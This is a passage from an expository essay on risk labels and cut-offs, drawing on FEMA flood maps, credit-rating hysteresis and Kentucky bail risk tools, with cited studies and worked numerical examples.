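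Mulder estimates that correctly classifying a high-risk home is worth $22,945 to society over 30 years if the home already exists, and $48,840 if it is new, because the builder can still elevate it. Multiplying the figure for existing homes by the six million high-risk homes that First Street estimates are outside the flood zone gives about $138 billion.

This total depends on several strong assumptions. It assumes that First Street's count is right and that the benefit estimated from a sample of remapped and coastal areas applies to all six million homes. It also assumes that expected losses at high-risk homes will grow by 79% between 2020 and 2050, as First Street's model projects for Florida, and that the improved map never labels a safe home as high-risk. The last assumption seems optimistic because flood models often disagree about individual places, as the comparison in Los Angeles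 showed.

The most debatable assumption is that owners value insurance correctly once they know they are in the zone. Mulder calculates that the label raises the amount a typical marginal buyer would pay for insurance from $530 to $3,315 a year, although insuring such a home costs about $1,500. People may reasonably pay extra to avoid a disastrous loss, but if the label moves some of them from underestimating the risk to overestimating it, part of the estimated benefit is not real.

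Owners can also lose even if society gains. Over 30 years, an owner whose existing home moves into the zone loses a premium subsidy worth $18,540 and gains about $17,770 from better insurance decisions. If buyers then pay less for the home because it costs more to insure, the owner is clearly worse off.

FEMA has since changed how it prices flood insurance. According to FEMA's *Flood Insurance Data and Analytics*, its current method, Risk Rating 2.0, can distinguish between risks outside the high-risk zones. A homeowner there may now learn something about their flood risk from the price of a policy, but only after asking for a quote.

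### Building and flooding just outside

If people treat the flood zone boundary as the edge of the danger, developers might build just beyond it. In *The safe development paradox of the United States regulatory floodplain*, Sanchez, Lawrimore and colleagues (2024) looked for this pattern in 2,330 counties. In 2019, 24% of all developed land lay within 250 metres outside the high-risk zone. Development covered 15% of the land in this strip, compared with 6% of the land inside the zone and 4% of the land over two kilometres away.

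These figures do not show that the line attracted the buildings. People tend to settle near rivers and coasts, and they would avoid the lowest ground to some extent even without a map. Between 2001 and 2019, developed land grew by 17% to 20% at every distance outside the zone, so building was not noticeably faster at the edge. Inside the zone, it grew by only 13%, which is consistent with the rules discouraging construction there.

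Floods also reach many buildings just outside the line. When Hurricane Florence hit Beaufort County, North Carolina, in 2018, about 2,000 of the flooded buildings, or 23%, were in the first 250 metres outside the zone. Petkov and Ortega found that Hurricane Sandy flooded about 30% of the buildings in the same strip in New York City in 2012, excluding apartment buildings, which was roughly a third of the rate inside the zone. Neither figure gives the annual probability of flooding, because each comes from a single exceptional storm.

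Before Sandy, there were about 78 flood insurance policies for every 100 houses inside the zone and 26 for every 100 in the strip just outside, where insurance was voluntary. More than 250 metres from the line, there were almost none. Many owners just outside the zone therefore did not take the map to mean they were safe, although most did not buy insurance.

Flood insurance increased both inside and outside the flood zone after the storm. Inside the zone, the increase disappeared after three years, when owners who had received federal disaster aid no longer had to keep the insurance that came with it. Outside, the increase lasted for a decade or more. Petkov and Ortega conclude that people whose homes flooded there learned that their risk was higher than they had thought. Insurance was also cheap outside the zone at the time, which probably made it easier to keep.

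### What a crude line achieves when duties come with it

Ostriker and Russo provide stronger evidence that the flood-zone line changes where people build. They digitised early flood maps for parts of eleven Florida counties, most of them from 1977 to 1984. These maps were so imprecise that land just inside the line was much like land just outside, and development did not change sharply at the line when FEMA drew it. By 2016, land just inside was 9% less developed than land just outside. Using the original maps avoids a bias in newer ones, because owners of developed land have often had their property removed from the flood zone.

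Builders in the zone must raise the lowest floor of a new house to at least the height of the 1% flood. When communities joined the insurance programme and adopted this rule, the share of the zone's new homes built above that height rose from about 60% to 90%. Ostriker and Russo use these results in a model of the housing market to estimate that the regulations reduced expected flood damage to new homes by 60%. Raising houses accounts for three-quarters of this reduction, and building elsewhere for the rest.

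Mulder attributes most of the advantage of homes built inside the zone to information and to premiums that reward extra height, rather than to the building rule, because about 97% of those homes in the study were higher than the rule required. But the rule could also explain the extra height, since builders who must reach a minimum may leave a margin for safety. Ostriker and Russo found that raised houses in Florida did not sell for more than others, although their insurance was cheaper. If buyers will not pay more for a raised house, builders have little reason to provide one voluntarily. The rule is therefore the more likely explanation in Florida, although its effect is hard to separate completely from those of the maps and the insurance, which arrived at the same time.

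A 60% reduction in damage is large for a rule based on a simple flood-zone boundary, especially since FEMA and First Street classify more than a fifth of the properties in the Florida sample differently. But the regulations are expensive because they impose the same requirement on homes with very different risks.

Suppose a rule requires houses inside a flood zone to be raised, at a cost of $50,000 each. At a site just inside the line, raising the house prevents $20,000 of expected damage, so the rule wastes $30,000. At a much riskier site, it prevents $150,000 of expected damage, for a net gain of $100,000. But the riskier site may be a bad place for any house, and the rule discourages building there no more than it does at the first site.

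Ostriker and Russo estimate that meeting the requirements adds 25% to construction costs, while raising an average house in the zone prevents damage worth about 11% of its value. They compare the regulations with a tax on each new house equal to its expected flood damage. The tax would reduce damage by about as much, but it would give people a reason to avoid the most dangerous places without requiring expensive construction in safer ones. They calculate that the tax would produce a net benefit of more than $2,700 per new house, and the existing regulations at best about a tenth of that.

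The exact fraction is uncertain, partly because some of the estimates behind it have large margins of error. It also depends on why buyers avoid the zone. The model implies that they would pay 23% more for an equivalent house outside it, even though the difference in risk is worth only about 11% of the price. The regulations do some good overall if they mostly correct buyers' beliefs about flooding, but they may do more harm than good if buyers are mainly avoiding paperwork and restrictions on renovation, which are real burdens. Ostriker and Russo also suggest that buyers may overreact to the label because flood maps do not state the expected damage.

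### More labels, and labels without numbers

Adding categories can make a flood-risk classification less crude. First Street gives each property a score from 1 to 10, called a Flood Factor, based on its chance of flooding at least once in 30 years. In an experiment with house hunters, the property website Redfin labelled these scores "minimal" (1), "minor" (2), "moderate" (3–4), "major" (5–6), "severe" (7–8) and "extreme" (9–10). With a 30-year figure, buyers don't have to convert FEMA's annual one themselves, but the labels still have cut-offs between them.

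Buyers respond to these cut-offs. *The Price and Distributional Impact of Flood Risk Disclosure* (Billings, Calder-Wang and Liu, 2026) examines what happened when property websites across the country began to show First Street's ratings. Homes that just reached "extreme" sold for 3.3% less than homes just below the cut-off, which were labelled "severe". That is about $13,000 on a $400,000 house. The "extreme" homes also took a week longer to sell. Since homes just on either side of a cut-off have almost the same risk, most of this discount comes from the rating rather than the hazard. The score changes from 8 to 9 at the same point, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of the word from the effect of the number.

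The discount also affected who bought the riskier homes. Buyers of homes labelled "extreme" had 5.3% lower incomes than buyers of homes labelled "severe", and were more likely to use FHA-insured mortgages. A clearer warning can therefore shift risk towards people less able to pay for the damage.

A homeowner can at least look up what the 1% line on a flood map means, but Kentucky's judges had to guess how often "high-risk" defendants missed court or were arrested again.

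Judges with the same values can make different decisions if they guess differently about what a risk label means. Suppose two judges both think that jailing someone needlessly is as bad as releasing someone who then misses court or is arrested. Both would then jail a defendant only if the risk were above 50%. If one judge takes "high" to mean 65% and the other takes it to mean 30%, the first will jail a high-risk defendant and the second will release the same person. The judges disagree only about what "high" means, though an observer might conclude that the first is harsher. If the true rate is 40%, the first judge is jailing people they would release if they knew the number.

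"High" also leaves out what the defendant is at risk of doing. Suppose 30 of 100 high-risk defendants miss a court date, 8 are arrested for a non-violent offence and 2 for a violent one, with no overlap. The combined rate is 40%, but a judge mainly worried about violence needs to know about the 2%. A judge worried about missed court dates could consider a reminder or a lift to court instead of jail.

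The length of time also matters, as it does for a mortgage. A defendant with a constant 3% chance of arrest each month has a 3% chance of being arrested before a trial one month away and a 31% chance before a trial one year away. The same person could be rated "low" or "high" risk depending on how long the court's backlog delays the trial.

Labels are quick to use, which matters when a judge has only a few minutes to set bail, and they discourage arguments over whether a defendant's risk is 38% or 41%. A court could keep these advantages and still show the rate next to the label. For example, it could tell the judge that 40 of every 100 defendants at this level missed court or were arrested before trial, including 2 arrested for violence, and that the other 60 did neither.

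## How categories outlast the evidence: flood maps, credit ratings and bail tools

**Category persistence** means that a category stays in force after the data, the model or the conditions it describes have changed. This can happen because nobody has checked the category or because an organisation has deliberately made its labels hard to change. A court that shows judges a rate next to each risk label, for example, has to keep the rate up to date. If the share of high-risk defendants who miss court or are arrested has fallen from 40% to 25% in five years, the old figure misleads the judge.

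### Labels that depend on history

Suppose a person is labelled "high risk" when their score reaches 60%, and loses the label only when it falls to 40%. Anna's score rises from 30% to 50%, while Ben's falls from 70% to 50%. Their scores are now the same, but only Ben is labelled "high risk". This rule has **hysteresis**, which means the score needed to enter a category differs from the score needed to leave it.

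| Score today | Label today |
|---|---|
| 60% or more | High |
| Between 40% and 60% | Same as yesterday |
| 40% or less | Not high |

Hysteresis stops a label from flipping with every small change in a score, just as it stops a thermostat from switching the heating on and off every few minutes. If a score is 48%, 52%, 49% and 51% in four successive months, a single cut-off at 50% changes the label three times, although the risk has hardly changed. Under the 60/40 rule, the label stays the same because the score never rises above 60% or falls below 40%.

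The right distance between the two cut-offs depends on the loss from changing a label and how long the new score will last. Suppose both kinds of error are equally bad, so the ordinary cut-off is 50%, and their losses are scaled to add up to 1. Each year in the wrong category then brings an average loss equal to the distance between the score and the cut-off, which is 0.05 for a score of 55%. If changing the label brings a loss of 0.2 and the new score will last two years, a change is worthwhile only when the score is at least 10 points from the cut-off, which gives the 60/40 rule. If the new score will last ten years, the cut-offs should be 52% and 48%. The calculation is simplified, but it shows that using two cut-offs (hysteresis) is hard to justify when changes in risk are long-lasting or labels are easy to change.

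More frequent reviews reduce delay but don't remove hysteresis. If an agency uses one cut-off but reviews cases only once a year, a label can be wrong for months, but the next review corrects it. Under the 60/40 rule, Ben stays "high risk" at 50% no matter how often the agency reviews his case.

An appeals process can also make labels depend on history. If only people who dislike their label appeal, the process corrects mistakes in one direction and leaves the opposite mistakes in place. Meta's strike counts also depend on an advertiser's past, but past violations are at least evidence about the advertiser. A cut-off can go out of date even when every score is accurate. This is a problem for AI laws that decide which models to regulate by the amount of computation used to train them.

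### What changed when FEMA redrew its maps

Flood maps are supposed to be updated at least every five years, but Weill found that fewer than 20% of census tracts (small areas used for statistics) had received a second digital map. One reason is that maps take so long to make. A new one should take three to five years but often takes six and a half or longer, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to the National Flood Insurance Program (NFIP)* (2025). Some communities, especially rural ones, may still use maps from the 1980s.

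In 2005, FEMA began a large programme to replace its paper maps with digital ones. Weill compared the old and new zones in areas that had both, and used First Street's flood model to judge which homes belonged in the high-risk zone.

| What FEMA did | Properties | First Street's model agrees |
|---|---|---|
| Moved them out of the zone | 2.4 million | 1.7 million |
| Moved them into the zone | About 1 million | About half |
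| Left them outside, although the model puts them inside | 5.2 million | None |

By this measure, FEMA wrongly changed about 1.2 million labels and wrongly left more than four times as many unchanged.

FEMA had just updated the maps, so delay does not explain most of these omissions. The maps show flooding from rivers and the sea but generally leave out flooding from heavy rain, the main danger for many of the omitted homes. Redrawing the maps more often doesn't help if they still leave out flooding from rain, and Weill found little sign that later updates were better. The figure of 5.2 million depends on First Street's model being right.

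Many properties were removed from the flood zone for good reasons. Better data let mapmakers follow the terrain more closely, so the zone's boundary grew 37% longer while its area grew by only 6%. In New Orleans, many homes that were inside the zone on the 1984 map were outside it on the 2016 map, after heavy investment in levees, floodgates and pumps. But the national fall of 1.4 million properties in the zone is harder to explain, because scientists expect flood risk in the United States to rise.

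Both removals and wrongful omissions were more common in neighbourhoods with larger Black and Hispanic populations. Income did not account for the difference. Weill attributes it to links between race, exposure to rain flooding and mistakes in the old maps.

Redrawing the flood zones changed who had insurance. Weill compared neighbourhoods that received a new map with others that would later receive a similar one. For every five properties moved into the zone, about one more household bought flood insurance, and for every five moved out, about one dropped it. Two years after a new map, the number of policies had fallen by about 10% where the zone shrank and risen by almost 40% where it grew. When FEMA digitised a map without moving the line, insurance hardly changed, so the effect came from the new labels and not from easier access to the map.

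The insurance requirement explains some of the effect, and Weill could not fully separate it from changes in homeowners' beliefs. But beliefs seem to matter, because people just outside an expanded zone also bought more insurance, though they were not required to. Weill estimates that the new maps reduced the number of policies nationwide by about 100,000. That is a smaller drop than the one-in-five ratio would imply if it held everywhere, but the programme was meant to increase the number of policies.

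In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, published *Flood Insurance*. The report uses First Street's data to estimate that about 13 million high-risk properties are still outside the mapped zone. This is far more than Weill's 5.2 million, partly because Weill counted only places with both an old and a new map. GAO wants Congress to require FEMA to consider heavy rain when it decides who must buy flood insurance.

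### Who asks for a correction

Between updates, an owner can ask FEMA to remove a property from the zone by showing that the ground is higher than the map indicates. A community can request a change after building flood defences. According to the Congressional Research Service, these requests must be based on scientific evidence, and whoever makes one usually pays for it.

Flood maps can be corrected in either direction, but the incentives mostly favour removing properties from the flood zone. Owners inside the zone can save money on insurance and avoid building restrictions if they get their property removed, while owners wrongly left outside have little reason to pay a surveyor to prove that they belong inside.

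*To Appeal and Amend* (Lea and Pralle, 2021) compared the preliminary and current versions of recently updated flood maps. Changes during and after the appeals period removed a net 20,000-plus buildings from high-risk zones. Changes were more frequent in places with more expensive homes, newer buildings and a larger share of white residents. This fits the idea that wealthier people are better able to challenge a map, but it doesn't show that any particular change was wrong.

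Weill found the opposite racial pattern in the 2.4 million removals. The two results are compatible because they mostly concern different processes. FEMA's national programme moved millions of properties, while appeals moved far fewer. First Street's model supports most of the programme's removals, so Weill concludes that local lobbying is unlikely to explain most of them.

On 4 July 2025, a flood on the Guadalupe River in Texas killed at least 27 campers and counsellors at Camp Mystic, a girls' summer camp, as well as its owner. Foley, Keller and Mustian (2025) reported for the Associated Press, in *Camp Mystic appealed to remove buildings from FEMA's 100-year flood map*, that FEMA had placed the camp in the high-risk zone in 2011. After an appeal, FEMA removed 15 buildings from the zone in 2013. It removed 15 more, at a newer site nearby, in 2019 and 2020. Sarah Pralle, who co-wrote the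 study of map changes, reviewed the records and noted that some of the buildings were within two feet of the flood plain even by the camp's revised calculations, which left almost no margin for error.

The deaths do not prove that FEMA was wrong to grant the appeals. The flood was far more severe than the one on the map, which has a 1% chance of happening in any year. Chris Steubing, who runs an association of Texas floodplain managers, said that it might have destroyed the buildings even if they had been two or three feet higher. He also said that appeals can make maps more accurate, because owners hire engineers to study the site in detail. Keeping the buildings in the zone would have kept insurance and construction rules in force, but the county would still have lacked a warning system.

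First Street's model provides better evidence that the labels were wrong. It puts nearly all of the older site and most of the newer one at risk in a 1% flood. Heavy rain again explains part of the difference from FEMA's map. The newer site also lies next to a creek that FEMA's map doesn't treat as a danger. FEMA told the Associated Press that its maps are "snapshots in time" and do not predict where it will flood.

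One-sided appeals can improve a map and also bias it. In a made-up example, 1,000 buildings close to the line are all in the high-risk zone, but half stand above the level of the 1% flood and should be outside. Every owner pays for a survey, which has a 20% chance of being wrong, and FEMA removes any building that the survey places above the flood. It removes 400 buildings that belong outside and 100 that do not. The other 500 owners try again with new surveys, and FEMA removes another 80 high buildings and 80 low ones. After two rounds, it has removed 660 buildings, 180 of them wrongly.

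| | High buildings still inside | Low buildings now outside | Total mislabelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any appeals | 500 | 0 | 500 |
| After the first round | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| After the second round | 20 | 180 | 200 |

The first round of appeals reduces the number of mislabelled buildings from 500 to 200. The second leaves that number unchanged, but nine out of ten mistakes are now low buildings labelled as outside the zone. If each of these counts as four units of loss and each high building labelled as inside counts as one, the total loss is 500 units both before appeals and after the first round, then 740 after the second. An auditor who looked only at the share of correct labels would miss this increase.

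Pralle told the Associated Press that FEMA approves about 90% of requests. The rate may be high because owners with unfavourable surveys don't file, rather than because FEMA is lenient. If only the 500 owners with favourable surveys had applied in the first round, FEMA would have approved every request and 100 of those approvals would still have been wrong. To learn how many approvals are mistakes, FEMA would have to pay for independent surveys of some of the buildings it has removed. If it also surveyed buildings that have always been just outside the line, it would find mistakes that no owner has a reason to report.

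### Pricing each property but keeping the line

Under FEMA's old pricing method, if a new map moved an insured property into a more expensive flood zone, the owner could often keep paying the old zone's rate by staying insured. The owners of two identical neighbouring properties could therefore pay different premiums because one of them had bought insurance before the map changed. This practice, known as grandfathering, still applied to about 15% of policies in October 2023, according to the Congressional Research Service.

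Risk Rating 2.0, which FEMA began introducing in October 2021, is ending the use of flood zones to set insurance premiums. It calculates each premium from the features of the property and accounts for more kinds of flooding, including flooding from rain. But the line on the map still determines who must buy insurance and where the building rules apply. A house just outside the line can now have a higher premium than a house inside it, even though only the owner inside has to buy a policy.

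Premiums also take years to catch up with the new estimates because Congress limits annual increases to 18% for main homes and 25% for other policies. If the owner of a main home pays $1,000 a year and the full price for the risk is $3,000, the premium will take seven years to reach it, even if the risk stays the same. In *Flood Risk Mitigation*, Cackley (2026) testified to Congress for GAO that 66% of policies were still below their full price in December 2022. GAO did not expect 95% to reach it until 2037. This delay is deliberate, and it is not hysteresis because each premium keeps moving towards its target.

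The limits on price increases protect owners who bought a house when insurance was cheap, but they also make the price a weaker warning of flood risk. The Environmental Defense Fund's *New Study Finds FEMA's New Flood Insurance Pricing Improving Risk Signals* summarises research that found the new pricing method improved information about risk but reduced insurance coverage. The researchers recommend helping low-income households keep their policies. GAO has similarly asked Congress to replace the limits with aid for people who can't afford the full price, but Congress had not done so by February 2026.

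The method's future is still in dispute. In February 2026, eight Republican senators asked FEMA to halt the method (States News Service, *Kennedy, Cassidy, Colleagues Urge FEMA to Halt Risk Rating 2.0*, 2026). Their letter cites a FEMA estimate that about 77% of policyholders now pay more because of the change. In May, a council President Trump set up to review FEMA recommended keeping the method and working with Congress on affordability, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026).

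Congress has repeatedly postponed larger reforms. The Congressional Research Service's *FEMA Review Council Recommendations for the National Flood Insurance Program* (2026) counts 35 short-term extensions of the insurance programme since late 2017. The latest lasts until 11 December 2026, according to the National Association of Home Builders' *National Flood Insurance Program Extended Through Dec. 11* (2026).

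### Why credit ratings change slowly

Agencies such as Moody's and Standard & Poor's rate how likely companies and governments are to repay their debts. Standard & Poor's best rating is AAA, and each step on its scale, such as from BBB to BBB−, is called a notch. Unlike FEMA, these agencies deliberately keep their categories stable.

Rating agencies describe their approach as rating "through the cycle". They try to judge a borrower's long-term condition and ignore temporary changes, such as a fall in profits during a recession. They also avoid changing a rating unless they expect the change to last. Moody's said in 2001 that it acts only when a change is "unlikely to be reversed within a relatively short period of time". Only this waiting is hysteresis, because it affects how the score becomes a category, while ignoring the recession affects the score itself.

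Löffler (2002), in *Avoiding the rating bounce*, explains why an agency might want such a rule even without a business cycle. An agency that changes a rating every time a company crosses the boundary between two categories will often have to reverse itself. Small changes in a company's finances are more common than large ones, so a company that has just crossed a boundary is probably still close to it. In Löffler's model, a company exactly on the boundary has a 50% chance of being back on the old side a year later, and only an 18% chance of having moved all the way through the next category.

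To avoid this, an agency can wait until the company is some distance past the boundary. If it accepts a probability p of a reversal within m years, the distance is

√m × Φ⁻¹(1 − p)

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution and the unit is the standard deviation of one year's change in credit quality. For a 20% chance of reversal within a year, the distance is 0.84. A whole rating category is only 0.91 wide in the model, so a company has to move almost all the way through the next category before the agency changes its rating.

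Löffler simulated 10,000 ten-year histories for each of several policies, all starting with a company rated BB that had a 0.94% chance of defaulting within a year. The middle column below compares how often two successive rating changes went in the same direction with how often they went in opposite directions.

| Agency's policy | Same direction, compared with opposite | Typical chance of default a month before a downgrade |
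|---|---|---|
| Change the rating at once | 0.39 times as often | 1.04% |
| One cut-off, reviewed every six months | 0.80 times as often | 1.16% |
| Wait until a reversal within six months is at most 20% likely | 1.71 times as often | 1.30% |
| Wait until a reversal within a year is at most 10% likely | 4.01 times as often | 2.41% |

Real rating changes tend to go in the same direction. An earlier study, which Löffler cites, found an average ratio of about 1.75 for bonds issued between 1970 and 1985. The policy of waiting comes close to that ratio, but infrequent reviews do not. Under the waiting policy in the third row, 55% of ratings stayed the same over a year, compared with 35% for an agency that reacted at once.

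The simulation shows only that hysteresis could explain the pattern. As Löffler acknowledges, agencies would also produce a series of changes in one direction if they were slow to absorb news. Ratings of governments seem to involve some delay of this kind. *Why They Keep Missing* finds that agencies first decide whether a country is worth reassessing, because reassessment is costly, and that this decision depends on many things besides the country's economic condition.

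Altman and Rijken (2005), in *The effects of rating through the cycle on rating stability*, tested whether Standard & Poor's ratings lagged behind changes in companies' condition from 1981 to 2001. They used companies' accounts and share prices to predict what each rating would be if the agency responded immediately, then looked for the rule that best matched its actual behaviour. Under the best-fitting rule, the agency leaves a rating unchanged until it is 1.8 notches out of line, then closes about 70% of the gap for a downgrade and 60% for an upgrade. A company whose condition worsens by 1.5 notches therefore keeps its rating, while one whose condition worsens by 2 notches is downgraded by about 1.4 notches.

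This is wide enough to matter to investors. Two companies in the same condition today can have ratings more than three notches apart if one has been improving and the other declining. One could be BBB+, comfortably investment grade, and the other BB+, just below investment grade. The agencies do not publish their exact rule, so the 1.8 notches are an estimate. In a related paper, *The Impact of the Rating Agencies' Through-the-cycle Methodology on Rating Dynamics*, Altman and Rijken (2005) calculated that rating through the cycle makes ratings 3.5 times as stable, with the long-term outlook and the reluctance to change ratings contributing equally.

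### Do investors want stable ratings?

The agencies' main defence is that their customers want stability. Investors who must hold bonds above a certain rating may have to sell after a downgrade, and buying the bonds back after a reversal costs money. Prompt downgrades can also make a financial crisis worse if many investors sell at once. In January 2002, shortly after the energy company Enron collapsed, Moody's considered changing ratings faster. It consulted investors, companies and financial authorities, then kept its policy because investors said they valued stable ratings.

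In a 1998 survey that Altman and Rijken cite, however, 70% of investors thought ratings should reflect recent changes in risk even if those changes were likely to be reversed within a year. A survey by the Association for Financial Professionals, from the same year as Moody's consultation, also found dissatisfaction with how slowly ratings changed. Investors' preferences probably differ, since a pension fund that must sell after a downgrade has more reason to want stability than a bank deciding whether to lend tomorrow.

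A rating agency could keep its stable rating and publish its current estimate of default risk next to it. Löffler suggests that agencies either use a continuous rating or explain how far a company's credit quality can drift before its rating changes. If investors knew that a BBB rating could be nearly two notches out of date, they could allow for it.

Agencies may also prefer stability for their own reasons. Löffler (2011), in *Can Market Discipline Work in the Case of Rating Agencies?*, found that Moody's share price fell after it reversed its ratings, but did not consistently respond when highly rated borrowers defaulted. Moody's therefore has a financial reason to worry more about looking indecisive than about missing a default. It describes reversals as especially harmful to investors, so its interests and those of its customers may partly coincide.

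Keeping a rating stable can also make its eventual change more abrupt. Kiff, Kisser and Schumacher, in *Rating Through-the-Cycle*, conclude that through-the-cycle ratings are more stable at first but worse at predicting defaults, and more likely to fall several notches at once. A large downgrade can set off the forced sales that stable ratings are meant to prevent.

The best-known failure of a rating category came in the 2008 financial crisis. Banks had combined thousands of mortgages and sold claims on the payments in layers, with the lower layers taking the first losses. Credit rating agencies gave the top layers their highest rating, triple-A. In 2011, the US Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission reported that Moody's had eventually downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it had rated triple-A in 2006.

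Many of the ratings were too high from the start, so hysteresis was not the main cause of this failure. The top layer is safe if borrowers default for separate reasons, such as illness or divorce, because the lower layers can absorb a normal number of losses. When house prices fell across the country, many borrowers defaulted at the same time and the losses reached the top layer.

Investors had come to trust AAA ratings largely because of the record of companies and governments. In the historical data that Löffler used, no AAA-rated company had defaulted within a year. The agencies then gave the same rating to securities that had a much shorter record and failed in a different way. Investors who relied on the old default rate were judging these securities by evidence about a different kind of borrower.

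### Bail predictions from before a reform

Bail tools can go out of date because of the reforms that accompany them. A court might start sending text-message reminders or helping people travel to hearings, so that fewer miss court. But a tool trained on older records still predicts risk under the old system. Koepke and Robinson (2018), in *Danger Ahead*, call these "zombie predictions" and warn that they can make defendants look more dangerous than they are.

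Suppose a county adopts a tool and then introduces reminders, which reduce missed court dates by 40% in every category.

| Category | Missed court before reminders, per 100 | After reminders, if released |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 10 | 6 |
| Moderate | 20 | 12 |
| High | 40 | 24 |

If a judge thinks jail is justified only when the risk is at least 30%, defendants labeled "high" used to meet that standard but no longer do. The judge may not notice, because the label is still "high". Checking the ranking would not reveal the change either, because the categories are still in the same order.

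The old figure can stay in place when nobody records the outcomes that would correct it. If judges jail everyone in the high-risk category, nobody sees that only 24 of every 100 would now miss court if released, so the tool could keep its cut-offs through several reviews.

Reforms can make old predictions too low as well as too high. If judges start to release people they would once have jailed, the newly released group may include defendants who seemed risky for reasons that the tool does not record. The rate of missed court dates in a category could then rise, even if reminders make each person more likely to appear. This is a good reason to measure the new rates instead of assuming that the old ones are too high by a fixed amount.

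A county can correct its published rates before it has a new tool. In the example, if it released 500 moderate-risk defendants after introducing reminders, about 60 would miss court. That is 12%, with a 95% margin of error of about 3 points, so the old figure of 20% is clearly too high. The county could give judges the new rate, keep the existing checklist while it collects more data, and treat the high-risk figure as doubtful until it has recent evidence. It could also put an expiry date on every published rate, so that judges stop receiving figures that nobody has checked against recent cases.

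## How responsibility moves: bail recommendations and credit cut-offs

An expiry date on a published rate helps only if someone is responsible for renewing the rate. When a risk category leads to a bad decision, it is often hard to say whose mistake it was, because different people build the score, set the cut-off, apply the category to a particular person, and bear the loss if the category is wrong.

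| Role | Kentucky bail, 2011–2013 | US immigration detention | US mortgages before 2008 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Builds the score | State pretrial agency | Immigration agency | FICO |
| Sets the cut-off | Agency defines the levels, legislature attaches advice to them | Immigration agency | Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, or private investors (economists disagree) |
| Applies the category | Judge | Officer and supervisor | Lender |
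| Bears the error | Defendants jailed needlessly, victims of new crimes | People detained needlessly, victims of new crimes | Borrowers refused needlessly, owners of bad loans |

The people who bear the errors usually have none of the other roles. *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025) describes a man whom Kentucky police arrested in 2018 on drug, gun and traffic charges. The judge set bail at $7,500, which the man could not pay, so he spent 83 days in jail before his trial. If he would have come to court anyway, he bore the harm of a mistake by the judge that no record can reveal. But everyone would have known whom to blame if the judge had released him and he had then committed a crime.

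### Why advice might change a judge's decision

This one-sided blame is central to Albright's study of Kentucky. Before June 2011, pretrial officers could mention a defendant's risk level when they telephoned the judge. From then on, a new law required them to mention it and recommended releasing low-risk and moderate-risk defendants without money bail. The checklist and its cut-offs stayed the same, so Albright could examine the effect of the recommendation separately from the effect of the predictions.

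The advice was far more lenient than judges had been. About 90% of cases were low or moderate risk, but judges had been releasing only about a third of defendants without requiring money. To match that practice, the legislature would have had to recommend release only for scores below 4, but it used the existing boundary between moderate and high risk and so recommended release for every score below 14.

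Albright models the judge's choice as a comparison of two expected costs. Let P_d be the probability that a defendant stays in jail if the judge requires money, and P_m the probability that the defendant misses court or faces a new arrest if the judge does not. Let c_d and c_m be what each of these outcomes costs the judge. The judge requires money when

P_d × c_d < P_m × c_m

In Albright's model, the judge risks damage to their reputation. Albright assumes that if a defendant pays bail, leaves jail and then commits a crime, nobody blames the judge, who had at least been strict enough to require money.

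If advice matters only because it conveys a prediction, the new law should not have affected judges' decisions, since they already had the risk levels. If advice lowers c_m, because a judge can point out that the legislature recommended release, judges should have become more lenient in low-risk and moderate-risk cases. Their decisions in high-risk cases should not have changed, because the law gave no advice about those.

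Suppose half of the defendants who face money bail stay in jail, and a judge assigns a loss of 1 to each detention and a loss of 5 to each crime or missed court date after a lenient decision. Requiring money then has an expected loss of 0.5, so the judge requires it whenever the risk of misconduct is above 10%. If the advice reduces the loss for such a visible mistake from 5 to 3, the cut-off rises to about 17%. A moderate-risk defendant with a 15% risk now goes home without paying, although neither the defendant nor the judge's estimate of the risk has changed.

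### How much the advice changed

Albright tested these predictions on about 131,000 cases. The study leaves out many minor offences because the 2011 law also required police to issue citations for them instead of making arrests, which would have changed the mix of defendants.

The first method compares how decisions changed after the law in low-risk and moderate-risk cases, which then came with advice, and in high-risk cases, which did not. Relative to the cases without advice, lenient decisions in the cases with advice rose by about 15 percentage points from a starting rate of 31%, an increase of about 50%. The rate rose at every score from 0 to 13, but the proportional increase was largest near the top of that range. Among defendants with a score of 13, the rate of lenient bail was only 18% before the law and rose by about 10 points.

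The second method uses only defendants with scores near the cut-off of 14. After the law, those just below it were 12.7 percentage points more likely to receive lenient bail than those just above. The advice explains only part of this gap, because defendants just below the cut-off also had a milder label and fewer felony convictions. Both differences existed before the law, when the gap was 6.5 percentage points. Subtracting the earlier gap from the later one leaves 6.2 percentage points, or about 40% of the 16% rate of lenient bail among defendants with a score of 14.

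The advice may not explain all of this, because some judges may have ignored the risk levels until the law made officers mention them. Albright estimates how often this happened using the lower cut-off, between low and moderate risk. Defendants on both sides of that cut-off received the same advice, so a change in the gap there should reflect attention to the labels. The gap was 7.9 points before the law and 9.9 points after it. If judges used the labels in every case after the law, they had already used them in about 80% of cases before it (7.9 ÷ 9.9).

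Judges starting to pay attention to the labels in the other 20% of cases could therefore explain part of the 6.2 points. The milder label adds at most about 8.1 points of leniency when judges use it, so this new attention explains at most a fifth of that, or 1.6 points. The advice accounts for the remaining 4.6 to 6.2 points, an increase of roughly 30% to 40% for defendants near the cut-off.

That range covers uncertainty about the labels but not sampling error, which matters because there were less than three months of data from before the law. The estimate has also come down since Albright's March 2024 draft, which put the effect for these defendants at 50%.

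Albright also looked at defendants who faced only misdemeanour charges and scored zero. A judge who heard that someone had no criminal record and no other pending case could tell the risk was low without a label. Lenient decisions for this group still rose by about 15 percentage points, from 66%. An increase of that size is hard to explain by better information about risk.

### Is it really about blame?

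Albright infers from the pattern of judges' decisions that the advice reduced their liability. The court data do not record how much blame judges expected, and other explanations fit the same pattern. A judge might follow the advice out of respect for the legislature rather than concern for reputation. Overriding it also took slightly more effort, because the judge had to give a reason.

Judges may also have learned something new about risk from the advice. Since the labels did not include probabilities, a judge who learned that the legislature wanted moderate-risk defendants released could reasonably conclude that "moderate" meant a smaller risk than they had assumed. Albright's first theory does not allow for this, because it treats the advice as a repetition of the label. The result for defendants with a score of zero suggests that this cannot be the whole explanation, but it may be part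 of the explanation for defendants near the cut-off.

In the 2024 draft, Albright said the results were consistent with "reputational cover". In a later abstract, Albright says only that recommendations may change "the cost of certain decisions". This claim is easier to defend because it also covers effort and respect for the law.

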